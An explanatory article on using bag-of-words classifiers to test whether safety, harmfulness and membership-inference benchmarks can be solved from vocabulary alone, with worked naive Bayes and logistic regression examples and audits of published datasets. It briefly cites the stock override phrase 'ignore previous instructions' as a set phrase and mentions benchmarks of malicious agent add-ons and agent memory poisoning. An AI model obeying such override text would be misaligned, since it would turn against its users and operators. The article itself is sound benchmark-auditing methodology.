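# Bag-of-words baselines for checking safety and reasoning benchmarks

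## What an order-blind baseline asks of a benchmark

A bag-of-words baseline is a simple text classifier that researchers run on a benchmark to find out how well vocabulary alone predicts the right answers. One common way to build a benchmark for detecting harmful requests to AI systems is to combine a dataset of malicious requests, such as "How to make a bomb", with a separate dataset of ordinary instructions or factual questions, such as "suggest a name for my bakery". *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adopted this method from earlier work on harmfulness detectors. A program that answers "harmful" whenever a request contains *bomb*, *hack*, *kill* or *steal*, and "harmless" otherwise, could get a large share of the items right on such a benchmark without any grasp of what the person wants to do.

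The same program would misclassify "how do I kill a Python process?", a programmer's question about stopping software. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of this kind, with vocabulary close to that of unsafe prompts, and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. The counterpart of "kill a Python process" is "kill a person". Another safe prompt asks where to buy a can of coke. Röttger and colleagues call a model's excessive sensitivity to particular words or phrases "lexical overfitting". The keyword program has this fault because it relies entirely on particular words, but the benchmark made of two piles would hardly show it.

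Each request in such a benchmark is an item. Its label is the answer that the benchmark's makers count as correct, here "harmful" or "harmless". The intended judgement is the work they want a model to do to reach the label, which is to figure out what the person is after and whether it would hurt anyone. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The items are the problems, the labels are the numerical answers, and the intended judgement is multi-step mathematical reasoning. How a benchmark's makers choose its items matters a great deal because, as the paper also points out, the items are a sample from a much larger set that they could have used.

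Nobody can directly measure whether a model recognises harm, so the benchmark score has to stand in for it. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. A benchmark's validity therefore depends on the claim that its score is used to support. A score of 95% on the two-pile benchmark may be good evidence that a model can separate those two datasets but poor evidence that it can recognise a harmful request.

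A cue is a surface feature, such as a word, a length or a format, that predicts the label. A shortcut is a cue that a model uses in place of the intended judgement. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction between "shortcut opportunities" in data and the decision rule that a network learns. It gives the example of laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, so their success in the maze did not show that they could tell the colours apart. The odour was a cue because it varied with the colour, and it became a shortcut when the rats used it to find their way.

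A cue can be legitimate evidence rather than a flaw. For example, a careful human reader would also give weight to the word *bomb* in a request. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) single out a candidate cue for study without assuming that it is irrelevant to the label.

### From a sentence to a score

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, a textbook chapter, describe a bag of words as an unordered set of words that keeps their frequency and ignores their position. A bag-of-words model is a classifier whose input is the count, or just the presence, of each word in a text. Here are two instructions that someone might give to an AI agent with access to a server:

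- delete the log, keep the backup
- keep the log, delete the backup

Listing the vocabulary alphabetically and counting gives one row of numbers, a vector, for each instruction.

| | backup | delete | keep | log | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete the log, keep the backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| keep the log, delete the backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rows are identical, so a classifier that gets only the vector has to treat the two texts alike, even though a system administrator would care a great deal which one the agent had received. All 360 distinct orderings of the six words, most of them gibberish, produce this vector. A model is order-blind if it gives the same output for any rearrangement of the same words. In symbols, f(π(x)) = f(x) for every text x and every permutation π of its words.

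The usual bag-of-words baseline turns the vector into a single number with a linear score:

s(x) = b + Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x)

Here x is the text, and j runs over the vocabulary, the list of words in the training data. The term cⱼ(x) is the number of times word j occurs in x, or 1 or 0 in the version that records only presence. The weight wⱼ is the amount that each occurrence of word j adds to the score. A positive weight counts towards "harmful" and a negative weight counts against it. The constant b is the score of a text that contains no words from the vocabulary. Training on labelled items determines b and the weights. The classifier then answers "harmful" when s(x) is above a threshold, often zero. Jurafsky and Martin recommend ignoring words that never occurred in training.

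As an invented example, let b = −1, let *kill* have weight 2 and *person* weight 0.5, and let the other words in these questions have weight zero. "How do I kill a person?" scores −1 + 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is above zero, so the baseline labels it "harmful". If the training data contained nothing about programming, *Python* and *process* are unknown words, and "how do I kill a Python process?" scores −1 + 2 = 1, so it is wrongly labelled "harmful" too. More varied training data might give *process* a weight of −1.5, which lowers the programmer's question to −0.5 and fixes the mistake. But a request to kill a person that also mentions a legal process then scores 0 and is no longer labelled "harmful". So besides ignoring word order, the baseline is limited by its linear score, in which each word contributes the same amount regardless of the other words present.

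### Accuracy, AUROC and the choice of test data

Accuracy is the share of items that a classifier labels correctly. It means little without a chance level, the score a classifier could reach while ignoring the text. For two equally common labels, the chance level is 50%. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so a program that always answers "safe" gets 250 of 450 right, or about 56%. On a benchmark where nine items in ten are harmless, the same program scores 90%, so a baseline accuracy of 91% would be only one percentage point above chance.

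AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this dependence on the mix of labels. It is the probability that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s(x⁺) > s(x⁻)) + ½ P(s(x⁺) = s(x⁻))

If two harmful requests score 2 and 1, and two harmless ones score 1.5 and −1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairs (2 against 1.5, 2 against −1, 1 against −1), so the AUROC is 0.75. A score unrelated to the label gives 0.5 whatever the label mix, and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score does carry information about the label, but in the reverse direction. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it needs no threshold. For the same reason, it does not show how a particular threshold would perform, or how many false alarms a detector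 would raise where harmful requests are rare.

Both measures also depend on where the test items come from. In the standard procedure, researchers split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. Test items then follow the same distribution as training items, a condition called IID (independent and identically distributed). Du, He and colleagues (2022) write this condition as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y) in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, where X is the input and Y the label. When the two distributions differ, the test data are out-of-distribution, or OOD.

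Geirhos and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a toy task in which a classifier must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always in the other two corners. A classifier could use shape, the number of white pixels or location. All of these rules work on test pictures from the same source, so the test score doesn't show which one the classifier uses. When the shapes are moved to new places, the location rule fails but the shape rule still works.

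It is natural to test a bag-of-words baseline first on held-out items from the same benchmark, because they contain the same cues as the items behind the score being interpreted. Items from other sources help show whether the link between words and labels holds more widely or is specific to one benchmark. A drop in performance on them isn't enough to show that the link is specific to that benchmark, since the new items may also be harder or use words absent from the training data.

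### Prediction, use and validity

The evaluated model is the language model, detector or probe whose benchmark score someone wants to interpret. A probe is a simple classifier or direction used to read a property, such as harmfulness, from a language model's internal activations. A linear probe has the same form as the score above, but it uses activations instead of word counts, and activations can carry information about word order and context that word counts lack.

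If the baseline does nearly as well as the evaluated model, that result directly shows only how well words alone predict the labels. We would need more evidence to conclude that the evaluated model is just matching keywords, or that the benchmark no longer supports its intended conclusion.

Xu and Gao (2026) write in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, "Predictability shows that a cue exists, not that the judge uses it." Their judge is a language model that has to locate the faulty step in an agent's work. Agreement between the baseline and the evaluated model doesn't show use either. A model with an excellent sense of harm will also answer "harmful" to most requests that contain *bomb*, because on those items the cue and the right answer coincide. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore audit guards, systems that approve or block an agent's actions, in three steps. They test whether a crude rule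 predicts the labels, then whether the guard's decisions correlate with the cue, and finally whether those decisions change when an editor alters the cue but leaves the substance of the item alone. Only the editing test comes close to showing that the guard uses the cue.

The baseline learns its weights from the benchmark's own labels. Suppose that, by an accident of collection, *please* occurs mainly in the harmless half of one dataset. A detector trained on the same labels can learn to rely on that pattern. A language model that answers the items without such training is unlikely to do so, though it may already associate *bomb* with harm from its earlier training. The same baseline score should therefore cause more worry about the detector's results than about the language model's.

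A benchmark's validity depends on the conclusion drawn from it. A strong baseline weakens the inference from "this model scored well" to "this model judges harm", because a simpler explanation also fits the score, but it does not show that the model lacks judgement. Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, to this situation. They argue that a system should not be credited with a high-level ability when shortcut learning is an adequate explanation, though they add that neural networks can still acquire such abilities. Even if an editing test showed that the evaluated model does not rely on keywords, the benchmark would still be poor for comparing it with models that do, since both kinds could earn the same score. A weak baseline does not show that a benchmark is valid, because the labels may be wrong or the items may poorly represent what the benchmark is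 meant to measure.

### Relatives of the method

A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of an item, such as the answer options without the question. In language inference, researchers have used classifiers that label the relation between two sentences after reading only one of them. Xu and Gao call the general method input restriction. If a predictor can still recover the label from a reduced version of the input, the label does not require the missing part. A bag-of-words baseline relies on similar reasoning, but it keeps every word and removes the word order. The two restrictions can also be combined, as when a bag-of-words model reads only the answer options.

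A score well above chance without the question points to a defect in the items, because there is often no legitimate way to choose between the answers alone. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes how this can happen in two-option tests when correct and incorrect answers differ systematically in surface form. A high bag-of-words score is weaker grounds for suspicion, because a bag of words retains a good deal of legitimate evidence. The words of a request usually reveal its topic, which often bears on harm, so someone has to check which words produced the score.

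Both methods belong to the study of shortcut learning, where Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking whether a baseline does surprisingly well without the intended features. A bag-of-words baseline can detect only some shortcuts. Du and colleagues list several kinds of bias that language models can exploit: particular words, overlap between two parts of an item, the position of the answer, and style. A linear score over word counts can pick up particular words and any style that shows in word choice. It also picks up some information about length, because the counts add up to the number of words in the text that are in its vocabulary. It can't detect the position of an answer, because the counts discard word order, or overlap between a question and its answer, because a plain sum over pooled counts has no term for it. A benchmark can therefore contain many position and overlap cues even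 if the baseline stays at chance.

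## Building and scoring the baseline

Running this check on a benchmark requires choosing a label to predict, the text to predict it from, a way to turn that text into numbers, a classifier, and the items to hold back for scoring. None of this needs special hardware, but some of these choices change the result by ten percentage points or more.

Many of the real examples below come from membership inference, the task of deciding whether a text was in a language model's training data. It is a convenient test case because researchers know in advance what the baseline should score. If they pick the members (texts the model trained on) and the non-members at random from the same collection, the two groups won't differ systematically in wording, so a bag-of-words model should score at chance.

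### The label and the text

Datasets of harmful and harmless requests already come with labels, but a multiple-choice benchmark needs a small conversion. One way is to pair the question with each answer option and label each pair "correct" or "incorrect". The baseline's answer is the option with the highest score, so chance is 25% with four options. In a linear model, the question's words add the same amount to all four scores, so the choice depends only on the words in the options.

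Benchmarks that ask for free text have no fixed set of labels. If the responses fall into a few classes, such as refusing and complying, the classifier can predict the class. Otherwise, it can predict whether a judge, either a person or a language model, will pass or fail each response. Each verdict applies to one evaluated model's response, so the result partly reflects that model and that judge.

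The result also depends heavily on which text the classifier reads. If it reads only the responses, the result shows how closely the judge's verdicts follow vocabulary, for instance whether the judge passes nearly everything that contains "I can't help with that". If it reads only the prompts, the result shows whether the model's failures cluster by topic. If a model fails most chemistry questions, the judge's verdicts will be easy to predict from the prompts, even if nothing is wrong with the benchmark.

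A sensible default is to give the baseline the same input as the evaluated model (or, for a verdict, the same input as the judge), and then to repeat the run with parts of that input removed. AI agent transcripts need particular care because they contain tool names, timestamps and boilerplate, which may differ between the two labels for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

The choice of text can affect a baseline's score. In *SoK*, a review of membership inference on language models, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a bag-of-words classifier to separate members from non-members among books from Project Gutenberg, an online library. On full books, it reached an AUROC of 0.997. The library adds template text at the beginning and end of its books and has changed the wording over the years, so the researchers cut the first and last 10% of each book and tried again. The AUROC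 fell to 0.889, which is still high, but the signal now came from the books themselves.

### Counts, presence and TF-IDF

The simplest features are raw counts. In a long transcript where *file* occurs sixty times, that one word can dominate the score, and recording only presence or absence avoids the problem. TF-IDF keeps the counts but gives less weight to words that occur in many texts:

tfidfⱼ(x) = cⱼ(x) × log(N / nⱼ)

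Here N is the number of training texts and nⱼ is the number that contain word j. If 900 of 1,000 training prompts contain *the*, each occurrence counts for log(1000/900), or about 0.11. If only five contain *detonator*, each occurrence counts for log(1000/5), or about 5.3. Software packages use slightly different versions of the formula. Many also rescale each text's numbers to the same overall size, which removes most of the information about length.

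The vocabulary and the values of nⱼ should come from the training items alone, since otherwise information about the test items leaks into the features. It is also common to drop rare words. Meeus and colleagues kept only words found in at least 5% of the training documents, which is reasonable for books but would be far too strict for short prompts. With 360 training prompts, the rule would remove every word that occurs in fewer than 18 of them, probably including *bomb*. A minimum of two or three prompts makes more sense.

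Many baselines published under the name "bag-of-words" also count bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words, so they capture some word order. Such a model can distinguish "delete the log, keep the backup" from "keep the log, delete the backup" because only the first contains the bigram "log keep" (ignoring the comma). Counting short runs of characters can also capture some word order when the runs cross the space between two words.

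*When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026), a study of whether a language model's internal routing reveals its training data, tests these versions separately. Its checks include a classifier on single words plus bigrams with TF-IDF, one on runs of three to five characters, one on a plain bag of words, and one on hand-made surface statistics. Published baselines should likewise report the single-word score separately, even if adding bigrams raises it. The difference between the two scores shows how much short phrases add, and only the single-word score supports a claim about vocabulary alone.

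### Fitting the classifier

Naive Bayes is the easiest classifier to follow by hand. It estimates how often each word occurs in each class, then calculates which class makes a new text more probable:

P(class | x) ∝ P(class) × Πⱼ P(j | class)^cⱼ(x)

The method is "naive" because it multiplies the probabilities as if words occurred independently of each other. Suppose that the training data consist of four invented prompts:

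- harmful: "build a bomb", "steal a bomb"
- harmless: "build a shed", "paint a shed"

The vocabulary has six words, and each class contains six words of text in total. Add-one smoothing adds 1 to every count, so the probability of a word in a class is its count plus 1, divided by 6 + 6 = 12.

| Word | Count, harmful | Count, harmless | P(word given harmful) | P(word given harmless) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
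| a | 2 | 2 | 3/12 | 3/12 | 0 |
| bomb | 2 | 0 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1.10 |
| build | 1 | 1 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 0 |
| paint | 0 | 1 | 1/12 | 2/12 | −0.69 |
| shed | 0 | 2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | −1.10 |
| steal | 1 | 0 | 2/12 | 1/12 | 0.69 |

Now take the new prompt "steal a shed". Half of the training prompts are harmful, so the two products are:

- harmful: 1/2 × 2/12 × 3/12 × 1/12 = 6/3456
- harmless: 1/2 × 1/12 × 3/12 × 3/12 = 9/3456

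The probability of "harmful" is 6/(6 + 9), or 40%, so the classifier wrongly labels the prompt "harmless". *Shed* outweighs *steal* only because it happens to occur twice in four prompts. Without smoothing, both products would be zero, since no harmful prompt contains *shed* and no harmless one contains *steal*.

Taking logarithms turns the product into the linear score s(x) from the previous section. The weight of a word is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability in harmful prompts to its probability in harmless ones, and the constant b is zero here because the classes are equally common. "Steal a shed" scores 0.69 + 0 − 1.10 = −0.41, which is below zero, so it is again classified as harmless.

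Logistic regression uses the same linear score but sets all the weights jointly. With labels yᵢ of +1 and −1, it looks for the weights and constant that minimise

½ Σⱼ wⱼ² + C Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ s(xᵢ)))

The first sum is an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small, and a smaller C makes it stronger. Some penalty is necessary because a benchmark often has more distinct words than items, and an unpenalised model can then usually fit every training label, even random ones. The second sum grows when items get scores on the wrong side of zero. Logistic regression fits all the weights together, which helps with set phrases. If *ignore*, *previous* and *instructions* nearly always occur together, naive Bayes counts them as three separate pieces of evidence, while logistic regression splits the weight among them.

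*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting malicious add-ons for AI agents, publishes baseline settings that others can copy. Its word baseline uses TF-IDF and logistic regression with C = 1.0, an L2 penalty and class weights that compensate for the surplus of malicious items. The settings stay fixed across all splits and three random seeds. Fixing them in advance stops researchers from trying many versions and publishing only the best.

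A nonlinear classifier can also ignore word order. Meeus and colleagues used a random forest, in which 500 small decision trees vote on the label. Unlike a linear score, trees can respond to combinations of words.

### Held-out items, groups and matched pairs

Only the score on items the classifier did not train on is informative. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) point out in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that some combination of words will always separate the training items, if only by reproducing their exact text. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the items into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every item has a score from a model that did not train on it.

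Related items need a grouped split, which keeps, for example, all variants of one template together. If a benchmark has 50 templates with 20 variants each, random folds put variants of nearly every template in both the training and test data, and the baseline can succeed by recognising templates. On BookMIA, a set of book excerpts, Das and colleagues got a bag-of-words AUROC of 0.914 with a random split and 0.803 when no author appeared in both training and test data. Some of the original score therefore came from cues such as characters' names, but most of the advantage over chance remained.

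The same thing happens with features other than words. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a logistic regression classified attacks on AI agents as successful or failed based on the agents' behaviour. Its AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.922 when all runs with the same combination of model and defence were kept on one side of the split.

The random split is still the fair comparison for a detector trained on a random part of the benchmark, because the detector could also memorise authors or templates. A language model that never trained on the benchmark's labels could not do this, so the grouped split is the better comparison for it.

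Splitting matched pairs between the training and test data can push accuracy well below 50%. Suppose a benchmark labels "how do I open the lock on my garage?" harmless and "how do I open the lock on his garage?" harmful, and no other item mentions locks or garages. If only the harmful version is in the training data, *lock* and *garage* get positive weights, and the classifier labels the harmless version harmful. If only the harmless version is in the training data, the classifier makes the opposite mistake. With five random folds, about 80% of test items have their twin in the training data.

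An accuracy of 35% on such a benchmark may be an artefact of the split. Keeping both versions of each pair on the same side of the split prevents this. When both are in the training data, *lock* and *garage* occur once under each label and cancel out, so the classifier has to rely on the words that differ, here *my* and *his*. The baseline should measure whether those words also separate the pairs in the test data.

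### Controls

The simplest control is a program that always gives the most common answer. It scores 50% on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, however uneven the label mix is.

The number of words in a text can serve as a score without any training, and its AUROC shows how well length alone separates the labels (a value far below 0.5 means that the positive items are shorter). If length reaches 0.90 and the bag of words 0.92, presenting the result as a finding about vocabulary would be misleading. *MaliciousSkillBench* has a broader control of this kind, a logistic regression that uses only five numbers describing an item's format.

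For a permutation null, researchers shuffle the labels at random, repeat the entire procedure, including the selection of the vocabulary, and record the score. Many repetitions show what the baseline scores when words and labels have no connection. If k of B shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator because the real labelling is one of the possible labellings. With 20 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, however strong the baseline is. If just one shuffle scores at least as high as the real labelling, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses this formula with 199 shuffles to test whether a model has trained on a benchmark, so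 the lowest possible p-value is 1/200. A bag-of-words model trains so quickly that 999 shuffles are usually practical.

The shuffling has to preserve the structure of the data. For matched pairs, it should either swap the two labels within a pair or leave them alone, so that every pair still has one of each. The shuffled scores can also reveal a bad split, because they will centre below 50% if a random split has separated the members of each pair.

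Small benchmarks leave a lot of uncertainty. The usual approximation for the 95% confidence interval of an accuracy p on n independent items is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 60% on 100 items has a margin of 9.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6% and the baseline could be almost useless or quite strong. With 1,000 items, the margin shrinks to 3.0 points and the interval to between 57% and 63%.

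For an AUROC near chance, the standard error is roughly √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative items. With 1,000 of each, this gives 0.0129. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got almost the same figure, 0.0128, in *CheckMIABench* by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test items with replacement and recomputing the AUROC each time. Bootstrapping also works when the AUROC is not near chance. If items come in groups, the bootstrap should draw whole groups, because twenty variants of one template contain much less information than twenty unrelated prompts.

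The "±" in a published result is not always a confidence interval. Meeus and colleagues, for example, give the standard deviation over five runs.

### Membership inference: the audits of 2024

A membership inference attack is a program that queries a language model and scores how likely each text is to have been in the model's training data. Many attacks rely on the probability that the model assigns to the text, which tends to be higher for text it was trained on. People want to use these attacks to detect copyright violations, privacy leaks and benchmark questions that were included in training data by accident.

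To test an attack, researchers need known members and non-members. Few developers set aside a random part of their data for this, so researchers collected non-members afterwards, often from texts written after the model's training data ended. WikiMIA uses Wikipedia articles about events, with those from before 2017 as members and those from after the start of 2023 as non-members. The articles are full of dates, so the two groups can be told apart without a language model.

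Das and colleagues tested eight such datasets with "blind" methods, which never query the language model. One method looked for dates. Another was a bag-of-words classifier trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, with results combined over ten folds. A third picked out words, short phrases or runs of characters that occur much more often in members than in non-members. Some results are true positive rates (TPR), the share of members a method finds when it wrongly flags only 5% or 1% of non-members.

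| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack (%) | Blind method (%) | Type of blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% | 43.2 | 94.7 | bag of words |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 88.0 | 91.4 | bag of words |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUROC | 79.6 | 79.9 | selected phrases |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 74.5 | 75.3 | bag of words |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% | 5.9 | 10.6 | dates |
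| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% | 2.5 | 2.7 | selected words |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% | 2.5 | 8.9 | selected characters |
| Project Gutenberg | TPR at 1% | 18.8 | 55.1 | selected phrases |

Only three of these eight results come from a bag-of-words model, and margins of 0.2 or 0.3 points are too small to show that the blind method is better. But it only has to match the attack, because if a program with no access to the language model does as well, the attack's score is no evidence that it extracted anything from the model. On WikiMIA, even the date check found 52.3% of members, more than the best attack.

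The TPR at a low false positive rate is worth reporting alongside the AUROC, which can stay close to 0.5 even when a few items are completely identifiable. In LAION-MI, for example, the captions were chosen to be hard to tell apart on average. But the non-member captions were machine-translated, and the translation program never produced certain characters, such as the non-breaking space. That character occurs in 0.3% of member captions and almost no non-member captions.

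Meeus and colleagues audited an overlapping set of datasets using only single words, training on 80% of the documents and testing on the rest. The AUROC was 0.988 and 0.994 on two versions of WikiMIA and 0.937 on BookMIA. It was lower on arXiv papers (0.690), Stack Exchange posts (0.612) and arXiv abstracts (0.596), which rarely contain dates.

They also ran the check on the Pile, a large public collection of training text with an official random test set, where it should find no signal. On seven of the Pile's subsets, the bag-of-words AUROC was between 0.481 and 0.551, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This makes the high scores elsewhere much more convincing, because it shows that the procedure doesn't find a signal in everything.

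Filtering can easily spoil random selection, though. Some texts in the Pile's test set share long passages with the training set, so the MIMIR benchmark excludes the non-members with the most overlap. Meeus and colleagues found that with a mild filter, the baseline stayed near chance on most subsets but reached 0.679 on computer code from GitHub. With a strict filter, it reached 0.860 on code and 0.730 on arXiv papers.

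Wang, Wang and colleagues explain in *CheckMIABench* how removing duplicates after a random split can make the training and test sets differ in content. If both copies of a rare document are in the training set, removing duplicates there leaves one. If both are in the test set, and the filter only compares test documents with training documents, both remain. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it avoids this problem.

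### Newer datasets, 2025 and 2026

Datasets with a date gap kept appearing after these audits. WikiMIA-24 moved the date for non-members forward but kept the same collection method, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) warned that the dataset probably had the same fault. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) confirmed this with a simple classifier that never queried the target model. The classifier reached an AUROC of 99.9% on WikiMIA-24, against 99.8% for the best published attack.

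The classifier did less well against the attacks on the other text datasets. On WikiMIA-hard it got only 57.7%, and the best attack got 64.0%. On two versions of VL-MIA-Text, a set for models that handle both images and text, it got 84.9% and 95.5%, while the best attacks got 96.2% and 99.3%. The attacks may be extracting real information from the model on these datasets, but the classifier achieved much of the same score without using the model.

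WikiMIA is still in use. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) compares attacks on 1,650 of its texts and reports AUROCs between 0.765 and 0.871 for the best of the older methods. Maricato's *Leak It* (2026), from the same month, reports 0.970 on 332 WikiMIA documents using TF-IDF word features and no language model. The samples differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the TF-IDF result makes it hard to treat 0.87 on this dataset as a success.

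Image and audio datasets can have the same fault. An image classifier in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reached an AUROC of 99.1% on one dataset without querying the model under attack. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026), acoustic features alone reached 99.8% on a standard collection of recorded speech, while the attack reached 93.8%.

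Researchers have also built cleaner datasets and used the baseline to check them. *CheckMIABench* relies on developers shuffling their data before training. For a version of the model saved at a given training step, members are texts the model had already processed, and non-members are texts from the same shuffled collection that it had yet to process. After training on 4,000 texts from each class, the bag-of-words model scored 0.505 on the Pile, with a standard error of 0.013, and 0.491 on Dolma, another public collection. Wang, Wang and colleagues report the best of three classifiers by test score, which biases the baseline slightly upwards and makes a result this close to chance more reassuring. On the Pile, none of the six attacks they tested was significantly above chance either.

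Shihab and colleagues fail any audit in which a text-only classifier can separate the two pools, whatever the attack scores. Six of their comparisons drew members and non-members from different collections and failed, with baseline scores of about 0.95. Random halves of a single collection passed, with scores between 0.48 and 0.54. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, list the bag-of-words model next to the attacks. It scores between 0.498 and 0.528 on five subsets of MIMIR, so vocabulary doesn't explain the attacks' results there.

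Maricato pooled several MIMIR sources and got a less clean result, a bag-of-words AUROC of 0.646, even though the members and non-members came from an official random split. The code subset that Meeus and colleagues flagged may partly explain this. Maricato then measured how much the baseline improves when combined with an attack that samples many continuations of a text's opening and checks whether they reproduce the rest. Adding the attack's score to the bag-of-words classifier raised the AUROC by 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.024), so there is no clear sign that the attack adds anything.

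A mismatch between members and non-members can also make an attack look worse than it is. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built two versions of a benchmark from the public training data of the OLMo 2 models. In the matched version, a search program picked members whose word frequencies, total length and (where available) dates resembled those of the non-members. In the mismatched version, members matched non-members only in number and length. On mathematical web pages, switching from the matched to the mismatched version raised one attack's AUROC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31, so subtracting a fixed amount could not correct the bias. The largest change for any attack was 0.42.

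*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports an even cruder mismatch. When the comparison texts were Stack Exchange posts, a test for whether a collection was in the training data flagged 13 arXiv papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials, even though the model had never trained on them.

In the matched version of *OLMo-Detect*, the bag-of-words AUROC is between 0.48 and 0.52 in all nine domains, while the best attack averages 0.68, so vocabulary probably doesn't explain the attack's success. But the baseline is a weaker check here than on a random split, because Shi and colleagues chose members whose word frequencies matched those of the non-members, and the baseline uses only word frequencies. Some domains are also small. The general web text has only 150 members and 150 non-members, so the standard error is about 0.033, and a true AUROC of 0.55 could produce a score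 of 0.49.

In that domain, a rule can separate the two groups perfectly. The members are pages that narrowly passed an automatic quality filter, and the non-members are pages that narrowly failed it. The filter uses only the text, so running it again would sort the pages without error. The difference in quality is tiny and probably doesn't help the attacks, but the baseline, which scored 0.49, doesn't detect it.

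## Finding the predictive words and judging whether they are shortcuts

A high baseline score does not show which words produced it. They may be words like *bomb*, which are legitimate evidence of harm, or words like *choices*, which might predict "harmless" only because the harmless items came from a multiple-choice quiz. Statistics can identify the predictive words, but a person has to judge whether they are shortcuts.

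### Reading the weights

A linear baseline has one weight per word, so the obvious first step is to sort the weights and read both ends of the list. The largest ones often belong to rare words that hardly affect the result. A more useful ranking multiplies each weight by the difference in how often the word occurs:

contributionⱼ = wⱼ × (mean of cⱼ in harmful items − mean of cⱼ in harmless items)

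The contributions of all the words in the vocabulary add up to the gap between the average scores of the two classes. Suppose *detonator* has a weight of 2.5 and occurs in 4 of 1,000 harmful requests and no harmless ones. Its contribution is 2.5 × 0.004 = 0.01. If *write* has a weight of only −0.4 but occurs in 10% of harmful requests and 45% of harmless ones, its contribution is −0.4 × (0.10 − 0.45) = 0.14, which is fourteen times as large.

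Logistic regression splits the weight among words that usually occur together, so each of them can look unimportant. Testing every word on its own as well helps catch these words. Reading some of the items that contain each word also helps, because a large weight on *shoot* doesn't show whether the requests are about guns or photography.

### Testing each word

To test a single word, take the n items that contain it. Let p̂ be the share of them with the label of interest, and p₀ the share to expect if the word had no connection with the label. Then

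z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. Suppose half of a benchmark's items are harmful, so p₀ = 0.5, and 65% of the items containing *download* are harmful. If 100 items contain *download*, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05 and z = 0.15/0.05 = 3. If 400 items contain it, the standard error is 0.025 and z = 6.

The link between *download* and harm is equally strong in both cases, but the evidence for it has grown. Any report should therefore give p̂ and n alongside z. A word with p̂ = 0.52 also reaches z = 6 if it occurs in 22,500 items, though it would barely help a classifier.

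Testing a whole vocabulary produces false alarms. An unrelated word has a chance of about 0.00135 of reaching z = 3, so among 10,000 unrelated words, about 13 or 14 will reach it by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false alarms by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) used a level of 0.01 for 28,000 words, which leaves 0.00000036 per word and requires a z of about 4.96. The word *download* meets that threshold with 400 items but not with 100.

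The correction is strict enough that it can hide a real problem on a small benchmark. With p₀ = 0.5, a word that occurs n times, all under one label, has z = √n, so it needs 25 occurrences to pass. Few words occur that often in 400 short prompts. The baseline can still score well by combining many weakly predictive words, even if none passes on its own.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, so near-duplicates can inflate z. *Intent Laundering* (2026), a study of safety datasets, found more near-duplicates in them than in equally large samples of the maths benchmark GSM8K. One remedy is to shuffle the labels of whole groups of near-duplicates many times and record the highest z of any word in each shuffle. A word passes if its real z is above, say, 99% of those maxima. This accounts for both the near-duplicates and the number of words tested.

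### Deleting words and rescoring

A deletion test shows how much of the baseline's score depends on its most predictive words. Researchers remove the 10, 50 or 100 strongest words from the vocabulary, retrain the baseline and score it again on the same test items. They should pick the words using only the training data. Retraining lets the baseline compensate by relying more on the remaining words. Without retraining, the test instead measures how much the original classifier relied on the deleted words.

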